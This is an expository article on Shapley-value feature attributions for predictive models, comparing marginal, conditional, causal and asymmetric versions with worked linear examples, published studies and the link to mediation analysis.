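# Causal contribution measures for model features, and how they compare with counterfactual decompositions of effects

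## The question, and the causal and game-theoretic tools it needs

A causal contribution measure divides a quantity among the variables that cause it. The quantity may be a model's prediction for one person, or an outcome in the world such as whether a customer renews a subscription. The variables are usually the model's input features. Mediation analysis, a related branch of causal statistics, splits the effect of one change to one variable among the routes by which it reaches the outcome. People read the numbers from both as measures of how much a cause mattered, but the numbers often differ. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes research on causal contributions as attributing an effect to its causes by their degree of "some notion of contribution". The phrase is suitably vague, since the measures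 define contribution in different ways.

Most of them start from a gap. A model f gives a prediction f(x) for a case with feature values x, and this differs from the model's average prediction. Each feature i gets a share φᵢ, and the shares have to close the gap:

f(x) = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, start from this equation, which fixes the sum of the features' contributions but not how much each feature contributes.

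Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) motivate the problem in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* with a video-streaming company that has data on its customers, such as sales calls, discounts, ad spending and monthly usage, and wants to know how much each feature contributes to retention. Their conference slides reduce the example to three features and one loyal customer, Alice. The company considers a policy of more advertising, more sales calls and lower discounts, and expects that Alice would cancel under it. The question is how much each of the three changes contributes to the expected cancellation.

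The example comes from *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, in which Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers from their own equations, so they knew the true effects. They trained a standard predictive model on the data and explained it with SHAP, a software package that computes feature shares. Larger discounts went with lower predicted renewal, although in the equations a discount slightly raises renewal. This happened because the sales force offers big discounts to customers who have little need for the product, and need was missing from the data. Ad spending raised the prediction, although its weight in the renewal equation is zero, because the company advertises more to heavy users and recent upgraders, who renew more anyway. Anyone who asks for "the contribution of advertising" therefore has to say whether they mean its contribution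 to the model's prediction, which is real, or to the customers' behaviour, which is zero.

Sales calls raise a different difficulty. In the renewal formula, a call has a direct weight of only 0.005. But each call also adds one to the count of interactions with the customer, which has a weight of 0.015, and adds 0.1 to product need, which has a weight of 0.18. Together, these indirect effects add 0.033, more than six times the direct weight. We cannot tell from the data whether sales calls should get credit for only the direct effect or for the indirect effects as well.

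### Structural causal models and the running example

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A structural causal model adds equations for these causal relationships. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: the variables to be modelled, a set of background variables, one function for each modelled variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes a variable's value from that variable's direct causes and background variable. The background variables, or noise terms, stand for everything that the modelled causes leave undetermined, such as a customer's mood on the day of the call.

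A model with two features is enough to set all the measures side by side:

X1 = N1  
X2 = X1 + N2  
f = X1 + 2·X2

The noise terms N1 and N2 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and are assumed to be normal where a calculation needs their full distribution. X1 could represent sales calls and X2 interactions, both measured from their averages, with f as a score for predicted renewal. The graph has arrows from X1 to X2, from X1 to f and from X2 to f. The case to explain has X1 = 1 and X2 = 3, so f = 1 + 6 = 7.

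Because the equations are known, we can compute the noise values from the data. X1 = 1 gives N1 = 1, and X2 = 3 gives N2 = 3 − 1 = 2. Substituting the equations into the prediction gives f = 3·N1 + 2·N2, which is again 3 + 4 = 7. The average of f is 0, so the amount to share out is 7.

### Observing, setting, and asking what would have been

Suppose we learn only that X2 = 3. This is evidence about X1, since a high X2 usually goes with a high X1. X2 is the sum of two noise terms with the same distribution, so each accounts for half of it on average, and the best guess for X1 is 1.5. The expected prediction is then 1.5 + 6 = 7.5.

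Now suppose that someone sets X2 to 3 from outside. This intervention, written do(X2 = 3), replaces the equation X2 = X1 + N2 with X2 = 3. X2 then carries no information about X1, whose mean stays at 0, so the expected prediction is 6. Interventions, unlike observations, are asymmetric. Setting X2 doesn't affect X1, but do(X1 = 1) changes the mean of X2 to 1, because the equation for X2 still holds. The expected prediction under do(X1 = 1) is therefore 1 + 2 = 3.

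A counterfactual is about a single case, such as what f would have been in the case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 3 if X2 had been 1 instead. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) gives the standard three-step method. Abduction infers the noise terms from what happened, here N1 = 1 and N2 = 2. Action replaces an equation, here the one for X2, with X2 = 1. Prediction runs the altered model on the inferred noise, so X1 is still 1 and f = 1 + 2 = 3.

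| | X2 = 3 | X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected f after observing X2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected f after setting X2 | 6 | 2 |
| f in this case, had X2 had this value | 7 | 3 |

All six numbers differ, and the 7 is the value that actually occurred. Between the two columns, f changes by 4 in the lower two rows, which is the coefficient 2 times the change in X2. It changes by 5 in the top row because the estimate of X1 changes too. The change is the same in the lower two rows only because the model is linear. The values in those rows differ because X1 = 1 in this case, while the population average is 0.

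Bareinboim and colleagues sort these questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining, and name the hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main theorem is that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one layer are not enough to answer the questions in the layer above. To see why, suppose the causal order in the running example is reversed, so that X2 is pure noise with variance 2 and X1 is half of X2 plus fresh noise with variance ½. If the noise is normal, the reversed model produces the same joint distribution of X1 and X2 as the original, so no amount of passive data could distinguish the two. But under do(X2 = 3), the expected prediction is 7.5 in the reversed model and 6 in the original.

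Experiments do not settle counterfactual questions either. If we keep the original causal direction but let N2 enter with a minus sign whenever X1 is negative, every experiment on X1 or X2 gives the same distribution of results as before, because normal noise is symmetric about zero. But the two sets of equations give different values for what f would have been in our case had X1 been −1. The original equations give X2 = −1 + 2 = 1 and f = 1, while the altered ones give X2 = −1 − 2 = −3 and f = −7. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, therefore states that computing counterfactual statements requires the structural equations, or at least some of their properties.

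### The Shapley value

Dividing a total among several contributors is an old problem in game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry traces the most popular answer to L. S. Shapley's 1953 paper on games with n players. The input is a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of players, namely what those players can achieve without the others. The output is one share for each player:

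φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to order the players before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order the players after i, and n! ways to order all the players. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average of what the player adds over all possible orders of arrival.

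Suppose Ann alone would sell 10 subscriptions in a week, Ben alone 20, and the two together 50. If Ann comes first, she adds 10 and Ben then adds 40. If Ben comes first, he adds 20 and Ann then adds 30. Ann's average contribution over the two orders is (10 + 30)/2 = 20, and Ben's is (40 + 20)/2 = 30. These shares add up to 50, and each person gets half of the 20 extra sales they make by working together.

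For a prediction, the features are the players, and v(S) is usually the expected prediction when the features in S take their values from the case at hand. Then v of the empty set is the average prediction, v of the full set is f(x), and fixing the features one at a time moves v from the average to f(x).

The Shapley value is the only division rule that has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total, v of the full set minus v of the empty set. This holds for each order, since the successive additions telescope, and so it holds for the average. Symmetry means that two players get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them. The null player property means that a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero. Linearity means that a player's share under the sum of two value functions is the sum of that player's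 shares under each.

The four properties concern v and hold whatever v is, so this uniqueness does not prove that Shapley values are the correct causal shares. Heskes and colleagues note that symmetry holds whether the unfixed features keep their ordinary distribution, follow their distribution given the fixed ones, or respond to an intervention on the fixed ones. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) go further and argue that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

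One of their examples uses the function f(x, y) = y², which ignores x. In the data, x equals 5 only in the rare case where y also equals 5. The prediction to explain is the one for that case, which is 25, while the average prediction is about 2.5. Suppose v is the expected prediction given the observed features. Because x = 5 implies y = 5, observing x alone raises the expected prediction to 25, just as observing y does. The two features therefore split the difference of about 22.5 evenly, and x gets about 11.25 even though f never uses it. This violates no axiom, because x is not a null player in v.

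The same thing happens in the running example. v({X2}) is 7.5 if it is the expectation after observing X2 = 3, and 6 if it is the expectation after setting X2 to 3. For X1, which has no causes within the model, observing and setting both give 3, and the full set gives 7 either way. With two players, switching from setting to observing moves half of the 1.5 difference, 0.75, from X1's share to X2's. The total stays at 7, the formula is the same, and all four properties hold in both cases. So as long as every order counts equally, a Shapley value can be causal only through v(S).

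### Four views of a share

Of the approaches that the following sections take up, two use the Shapley formula with different value functions, one usually applies it to uncertainty about f, and one starts from the effect of a change. For X1 = 1, X2 = 3 and f = 7 they amount to this:

- Marginal Shapley values credit X1 only for its own place in the function, where its coefficient is 1, and disregard anything X1 does to X2.
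- Causal Shapley values also credit X1 for the rise in f that comes about because a higher X1 raises X2.
- Intrinsic causal contribution credits X2 only for what its own noise term N2 adds to the value it inherits from X1, and measures this as a part of the uncertainty about f.
- Path-specific effects, which include the natural direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis, take a given change, say X1 from 0 to 1, and measure how much of its effect on f arrives by a chosen route such as the one through X2.

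## Explaining the function alone: marginal Shapley values

A predictive model is a program that takes one number for each feature and returns a prediction. Marginal Shapley values explain only this program. The main causal argument for them, from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), depends on distinguishing a customer's real features from the program's inputs, which normally have the same values. For example, the number of sales calls a customer has received is a real feature, and the model's input contains a copy of that number. We can change the copy without changing how many calls the customer has received.

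### From setting an input to taking an average

Janzing and colleagues draw a graph with three layers: the real features, the inputs X1, …, Xn, and the output Y = f(X1, …, Xn). Each real feature has an arrow to its own input, and every input has an arrow to Y. The real features may depend on one another in any way, but no arrow runs from one input to another. In ordinary use, each input equals its real feature.

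Suppose we now set the inputs in some set S to their values in the case at hand, written x_S.

1. The intervention removes the arrows from the real features to the inputs in S. Those inputs now equal x_S whatever the real features are.
2. The real features stay as they were, because no arrow runs back to them from an input.
3. The inputs outside S still copy their own real features, so they keep their ordinary joint distribution.
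4. The output is still f of all the inputs. Its expected value is therefore the average of f with x_S in place and the other inputs drawn from that ordinary distribution.

If R stands for the inputs outside S, the result is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the value function v(S) of the marginal Shapley value. The conditional Shapley value instead uses E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], which draws the remaining features only from cases that share the fixed values. In the marginal version, the remaining features still vary together as they do in the data, but their distribution doesn't depend on the fixed values.

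In the running example, do(X1 = 1) earlier gave an expected prediction of 3, because we intervened on the real feature and X2 rose in response. If we set only the model's input to 1, the real X1 does not change, X2 keeps its mean of 0, and the expected output is 1 + 2·0 = 1.

The derivation needs no causal graph of the real features. According to Janzing and colleagues, it requires only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. This is a considerable advantage because we often cannot determine from passive data which way an arrow between two real features points.

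Janzing and colleagues criticized the theory behind SHAP. By their account, Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v(S) as the conditional expectation, found it hard to compute, and approximated it by the marginal expectation, assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake, because the marginal expectation was the right quantity from the start.

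### The dispute with conditional Shapley values

For the case X1 = 1, X2 = 3, the two value functions give these results:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing fixed | 0 | 0 |
| v({X1}) | 1 | 3 |
| v({X2}) | 6 | 7.5 |
| v({X1, X2}) | 7 | 7 |
| Share of X1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(7 − 6) = 1 | ½(3 − 0) + ½(7 − 7.5) = 1.25 |
| Share of X2 | ½(6 − 0) + ½(7 − 1) = 6 | ½(7.5 − 0) + ½(7 − 3) = 5.75 |

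For a linear model, each marginal share is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, here 1·(1 − 0) and 2·(3 − 0). The shares therefore depend on the data as well as the function, through the means. Two features with equal values and equal roles in f can get different shares if their means differ, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the shares should differ, because the total to be explained is a deviation from the average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to it.

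The difference between the two kinds of share is easier to see if the function ignores X1, as the earlier function y² ignored x. Take f = 2·X2, which gives 6 in our case. The marginal shares are 0 for X1 and 6 for X2. Under the conditional value function, v({X1}) is 2, because someone who observes X1 = 1 expects X2 to be 1 too. Fixing X1 therefore adds 2 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its share is the average, 1. X2 gets the remaining 5.

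The amount that moves depends on how much information one feature gives about the other. In a linear model from *RelShap* (2026), the first feature completely determines the second, and accounting for this dependence moves exactly half of the second feature's marginal share to the first.

This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. Seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional Shapley values gave all seven a nonzero share. They warn that an auditor who finds such a share for a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

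Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the same behaviour can be useful. They trained a model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. A model can likewise depend on a sensitive characteristic through correlated features after its designers have removed the characteristic, and conditional values can reveal this. An auditor needs marginal values to check whether a program uses a field directly, but conditional values are suited to checking whether the scores vary with the characteristic. Chen and colleagues admit that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

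They conclude that the choice depends on the application, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further under the marginal ranking. This is expected because the log odds in their model are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly its coefficient times its distance from the mean.

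The second experiment was about finding causes in the world. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because a causal gene that the model had dropped could still get credit through genes correlated with it. But genes with no effect can get credit the same way, so the result supports using conditional values for screening, not as a measure of causal contribution. Marginal values did better when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so their weakness came at least partly from the model being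 explained.

Janzing and colleagues ran tests on simulated data and smartphone sensor recordings, and report that marginal values came closer to the correct shares. This adds little to their argument, because they used linear functions and defined the correct share as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear function, that is the marginal Shapley value itself. Anyone who prefers conditional values would reject that standard.

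Rozenfeld (2024) makes a stronger argument against conditional values in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. With two features, each feature's conditional value is the average of its shares under two orderings, which assume opposite causal directions. In the running example, if X1 comes first, it gets 3 and X2 gets 4, as though X1 caused X2. If X2 comes first, it gets 7.5 and X1 gets −0.5, as though X2 caused X1. The averages are 1.25 for X1 and 5.75 for X2. The 3 is the correct result of intervening on the real X1 in the original model, and the 7.5 is the correct result of intervening on the real X2 in the reversed model from the previous section. No causal graph without a feedback loop gives both. Rozenfeld concludes that using conditional values mistakes correlation for causation, and that nobody should use them when features are correlated.

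That conclusion follows if the shares are supposed to be effects, but not if they are supposed to measure how learning each feature's value changes an observer's expected prediction. Under the second interpretation, even the −0.5 makes sense. Given X2 = 3, the best guess for X1 is 1.5, so learning that X1 is only 1 lowers the expected prediction from 7.5 to 7.

### Inputs that never occur

Marginal averaging pairs the fixed inputs with values that may never occur with them in reality. When we fix X2 = 3 in the running example, the average includes cases with X1 = −2. That value is not rare in itself, but combined with X2 = 3 it would require N2 = 5, five standard deviations from its mean. Other combinations are impossible. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's features include age and possession of a driving licence, so the average can include licence holders who are too young to drive. According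 to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), such evaluations are known to inflate the apparent importance of correlated variables.

In a linear model these combinations do no harm, because only the means matter. To see what can happen otherwise, suppose that half of the people in the data are under 16 and have no licence, and that half of the rest have one. One program returns 1 for anyone with a licence. Another returns 1 only for licence holders aged 16 or over. The two agree on every person who could exist. For an adult with a licence, both return 1 against an average of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to share out:

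| | Share of licence | Share of age |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, first program | 0.75 | 0 |
| Marginal, second program | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Conditional, either program | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The marginal shares differ only because the programs would treat a licensed child differently. A critic would say this shows that the shares depend on something irrelevant. A defender of marginal values can reply that the programs do differ, because the second checks age and the first does not. The intervention is also possible, since anyone can run either program on a licensed child and see what it returns, even if no such child exists. Rozenfeld adds that the difficulty comes from sparse data and from models that extrapolate badly. On this view, it is a practical problem that one can at least partly fix, whereas conditional values are flawed in principle.

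This reply works if the aim is to explain the function, but it is less satisfactory if the aim is to learn how the model treats actual people. Training does little to constrain a model's behaviour on combinations of feature values that are absent from the data, so part of a marginal share may reflect behaviour that nobody intended and no customer will encounter. Someone could also design that behaviour to deceive. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator in the SHAP package. The attacker trains a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations show no discrimination.

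### Causes that act through other features

With f = 2·X2, the marginal share of X1 is 0, although raising the real X1 by 1 would raise X2 by 1 and the prediction by 2. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values can represent only direct effects. A root cause that acts strongly through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets no credit for those effects, which is not how people usually assign causes. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and in effect ignores the season. Marginal values give the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 degrees Celsius, even though 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter, and the season partly determines the temperature.

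Defenders of marginal Shapley values reply that the season's influence on temperature is a fact about the weather, not the function. Once the program has the temperature, it returns the same number whatever the season. Janzing and colleagues state explicitly that Y is the system's output, not a property of the external world, and that they take no position on how the real features affect one another. Crediting the season for its effect on temperature requires a causal graph of the real features, which causal Shapley values use.

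Both sides are right about their own intervention, which is overwriting an input field in one case and changing a real feature in the other. The difference matters for the loan applicants in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who recommend marginal values for telling people what to change after a refusal. Applicants can only change their circumstances, not overwrite a field in the bank's program, and changing one feature may change others. A marginal share can then misstate the size of the effect, or even its sign if the indirect effect is opposite to the direct effect and larger.

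There are conditions under which the function does reveal something about causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simpler measure than the Shapley value: the average change in the prediction when one input goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay as they are. They prove that this change is nonzero for the direct causes of the outcome and zero for every other feature, provided that:

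- the data contain all the relevant variables;
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome;
- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly;
- the independences in the data match those in the causal graph.

These are strong conditions. Cheng and colleagues give the example of ice-cream sales, which can raise a model's prediction of drownings without causing any. If hot weather explains the association, the effect of ice cream can disappear only if weather is among the inputs. When the data lack some direct causes but other features contain traces of them, false positives are possible. When a missing cause leaves no such trace, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal reading. The video-streaming company's data fail the first condition because they do not include the customer's need for the product. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem identifies only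 direct causes, so the season would still get no credit in the bicycle model.

### The name "interventional" and the current state of the dispute

Many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional". Chen and colleagues use this name and write their value function with the do-operator, but they explain that their intervention breaks the dependence between the fixed features and the rest. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "interventional conditional expectation" for an average over the marginal distribution. The name is correct if the intervention is on the program's inputs. But a reader who knows causal inference may well take it to mean an intervention on the real features, which would change v({X1}) from 1 to 3 in the running example. Heskes and colleagues called their own values "causal" because "interventional" was already taken.

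Researchers still do not agree on a default. In February 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard and set the marginal one aside. In September, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reported that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used SHAP method for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal version. It accepts that the marginal version has a principled causal interpretation as a statement about the prediction function, but develops a method for the conditional one.

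In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. For tabular data, they recommend using marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional values when features are structurally correlated, for instance when one column is a function of another. They also say that Janzing and colleagues' causal interpretation requires the user to specify the causal graph correctly. If they mean a graph of the real features, this is a misreading, because the derivation is designed to work without one.

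The survey's checklist for published studies includes an item for reporting the value function, with "interventional" among the possible answers. The survey defines the term with a formula, so its own usage is clear. Authors who report only the word would still need to say whether they intervened on the inputs or on the features.

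## Crediting a feature for its effects on other features: causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values result from intervening on the real features. Janzing and colleagues kept these apart from the program's inputs, and Heskes and colleagues deliberately do not. If fixing a feature means changing it in the world, other features can respond, and the value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

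To compute v(S), we set the features in S to their values in the case being explained, let the other features take values determined by their own causes, and average the resulting predictions.

In the running example, v({X1}) is 3, v({X2}) is 6 and v of both features is 7, as calculated earlier. The shares are:

X1: ½(3 − 0) + ½(7 − 6) = 2  
X2: ½(6 − 0) + ½(7 − 3) = 5

The marginal shares were 1 and 6, so one unit has moved from X2 to X1. Raising X1 by 1 also raises X2 by 1, which adds a further 2 to the prediction, but X1 is credited with only half of that. Setting X1 alone adds 3 to the average prediction and setting X2 alone adds 6. These sum to 9, which is 2 more than the total of 7 to be shared, because both include the 2 added by moving X2 from 0 to 1. Efficiency requires counting that step only once, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each feature.

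A causal Shapley value therefore doesn't predict what will happen if someone changes the feature. Marginal shares were a poor guide for loan applicants who want to know what to change, and causal shares are better but still approximate. Raising the real X1 from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the expected prediction, but X1's share is 1 in the marginal version and 2 in the causal version. Heskes and colleagues present their values as explaining a feature's total effect. That description is correct within each order, given the features already set, but not for the average over orders.

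### Direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues also split each share in two. Take one order, and let S be the features that come before feature i and R the features that come after it. Fixing i changes the expected prediction, and the change happens in two steps:

1. We put the value xᵢ into the function in place of the varying Xᵢ, while the features in R keep the distribution they had before. The resulting change is the direct part.
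2. We let the features in R respond to the new value of feature i. The resulting change is the indirect part.

In symbols:

direct = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S)]  
indirect = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S, xᵢ)] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S)]

The first term of the direct part is also the last term of the indirect part, so it cancels when we add the two. What remains is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the feature's whole addition in that order. Averaging each part over all orders splits the share. For the running example this gives:

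| | X1 direct | X1 indirect | X2 direct | X2 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 first | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| X2 first | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If X1 comes first, replacing its mean of 0 with 1 adds 1, and the resulting change in X2 adds 2. If X2 comes first, it is already fixed at 3, so X1 can't change it and has no indirect effect. X2 never has an indirect effect because only f depends on it.

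A feature's direct part can differ from its marginal share. The two agree for X1, but X2 has a direct part of 5 and a marginal share of 6, because in one of the two orders X1 has already raised the mean of X2. The direct and indirect parts also differ from the natural direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis, which describe a single change to one variable without averaging over orders.

The split into direct and indirect parts is useful when the function ignores a feature. With f = 2·X2, the causal share of X1 is 1, all of it indirect. *Null importance* (2026) includes a lemma that a feature's causal share must be zero if intervening on the feature never changes v, whatever else is fixed. X1 fails that condition even though the function does not use it. An auditor who wants to know whether the function uses a feature can look at the direct part, which is always zero for an unused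 feature, and read the indirect part as the influence that reaches the prediction through other features.

### Four causal structures behind the same data

To show what causal knowledge adds, Heskes and colleagues compare four structures with two features. All four produce the same joint distribution of X1 and X2, so passive data can't tell them apart:

- In the chain, X1 causes X2. For example, season affects temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals.
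- In the fork, X2 causes X1. Season is now X2 and temperature is X1, and the model predicts hotel occupancy.
- In the confounder structure, a hidden variable causes both. Obesity and sleep apnoea might share a genetic predisposition, and the model predicts hours of sleep.
- In the cycle, each feature affects the other, as when obesity worsens sleep apnoea and sleep apnoea worsens obesity.

The model is linear and ignores X1. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by one of Heskes's co-authors, tabulates the results for general coefficients. For f = 2·X2 and the case X1 = 1, X2 = 3, the shares of X1 and X2 are:

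| | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Conditional | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Causal | 1 and 5 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 1 and 5 |

Neither the marginal nor the conditional values change across columns. Causal values depend on whether X1 affects X2. In the fork and the confounder structure it doesn't, so X1 has a causal value of 0, although it is correlated with X2 and has a conditional value of 1. For the cycle, Heskes and colleagues assume the process has reached equilibrium, so that setting one feature shifts the other as much as observing it would.

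The causal row has only two different entries because the function ignores X1. With the original function, f = X1 + 2·X2, an effect of X2 on X1 matters too, and the causal shares of X1 and X2 differ in all four structures: 2 and 5 in the chain, 0.25 and 6.75 in the fork, 1 and 6 with a confounder, and 1.25 and 5.75 in the cycle. The confounder result equals the marginal shares, and the cycle result equals the conditional ones. Heskes and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, causal values reduce to marginal values if hidden common causes explain all the dependence between features, and to conditional values if mutual influence explains all of it. So anyone who reads marginal or conditional shares as the effects of real features is implicitly assuming one of these two structures.

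This sensitivity to the structure is also a risk. Someone who mistakes a fork for a chain gives X1 a share of 2 instead of 0.25, and cannot detect the mistake from the data. One precaution is to try several structures. Bucur mentions that Banerjee and colleagues considered three plausible partial causal graphs when they studied socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19.

Heskes and colleagues argue that causal shares make better explanations because they fit how people explain things. They rely on Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, a psychological account which holds that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and that what counts as normal depends on the context. A Shapley value is also based on a contrast, between knowing a feature's value and averaging over its possible values. In the bicycle example, the normal alternative for a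 winter day is a typical winter temperature, whereas marginal values use temperatures from the whole year.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

A year earlier, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. They kept the conditional value function but let the user choose how much weight each feature order gets, instead of weighting all orders equally. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1.

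They give up equal weights because the symmetry property can hide a known causal relationship. Suppose that X1 fully determines X2 and that X1 can also be worked out from X2. The two features then carry the same information about the prediction, so under the conditional value function symmetry requires them to have equal shares. Someone who knows that X1 causes X2 may prefer to give X1 all the credit.

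The other three properties, efficiency, linearity and the null player property, hold whatever the weights are. Frye and colleagues cite game theory results that only weighted averages of this kind have all three. The properties do not determine the weights, so the causal content of an asymmetric share comes entirely from the user's choice of weights. They describe two choices. The "distal" one counts only orders in which known causes come before their effects, which favours root causes. The "proximate" one counts only orders in which effects come before their causes, which favours immediate causes. The distal version is the usual one, and "asymmetric" refers to it here unless stated otherwise.

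In the running example, this leaves only the order with X1 first. X1 gets v({X1}) − 0 = 3, the full effect of setting X1 to 1. X2 gets 7 − 3 = 4, the effect of its own noise, since N2 = 2 and the coefficient is 2. Observing X1 and setting it give the same v here because X1 has no causes in the model. Heskes and colleagues show that the two versions agree whenever there are no hidden common causes.

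The conditional and causal value functions can give different asymmetric Shapley values when features have a hidden common cause. For f = 2·X2 in the confounder structure, neither feature causes the other, so both orders count. The conditional value function then gives X1 a share of 1, while the causal value function gives it 0, which is correct because no intervention on X1 would change the prediction. Heskes and colleagues therefore treat the choice of orders and the choice of value function as independent. Combining cause-first orders with do(X_S = x_S) gives asymmetric causal Shapley values.

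Cause-first orders also have an advantage with impossible inputs. Recall the two programs that check for a driving licence, of which only the second also checks age, so that they differ only for licensed children. Since age is a cause of having a licence, setting the licence to "yes" leaves age as it was, and licensed children enter the average. For an adult with a licence, the shares are:

| | Share of licence | Share of age |
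|---|---|---|
| Causal, first program | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Causal, second program | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Asymmetric, either program | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Symmetric causal values thus have the same problem as marginal ones. The asymmetric shares are the same for both, because age always comes first and the average includes no licensed children.

Frye and colleagues tried their method on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, including education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a relatively small share of the model's accuracy under symmetric Shapley values but the largest share under asymmetric ones, because it is informative about several of the later features. This result required only a rough division into earlier and later features, not a full causal graph.

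Frye and colleagues used a variant of the proximate choice to look for discrimination in simulated college admissions. In one dataset, gender affects admission only through the department that applicants choose. In another, men also benefit from referrals that the data don't record. They counted only orders in which department comes before gender, so gender's share measures what it adds once the department is known. That share vanished in the first dataset but not in the second. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were nonzero in both, so they couldn't distinguish the two cases. The test depends on a prior judgement that influence through the choice of department is acceptable.

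In a third experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. For the asymmetric shares, they added the steps in time order. These shares fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the symmetric shares stayed within one order of magnitude throughout. But each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a continuous signal, and its first moments are no more informative than the rest. They get the credit because they come first, and if the recording had begun half a second later, different moments would have received it. The asymmetric shares still measure what each step adds to the steps before it. When Frye and colleagues trained separate classifiers on longer and longer initial stretches of the signal, the accuracies closely followed the running total of these shares.

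### The objection from a link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when nothing about the data or the model has changed. Their example is the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so the average prediction is ½. Fixing one feature leaves the expected prediction at ½, because the result still depends entirely on the other. The first feature in an ordering therefore adds nothing, and the second adds the whole difference between the prediction and the average. When the function returns 1, that difference is ½, so averaging over both orders gives each feature ¼.

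Now suppose that X1 causes X2 but that the strength of the effect is zero. The data, the function and every v(S) stay the same. The symmetric causal shares remain at ¼ each, but the asymmetric shares use only the order with X1 first, so they change to 0 for X1 and ½ for X2.

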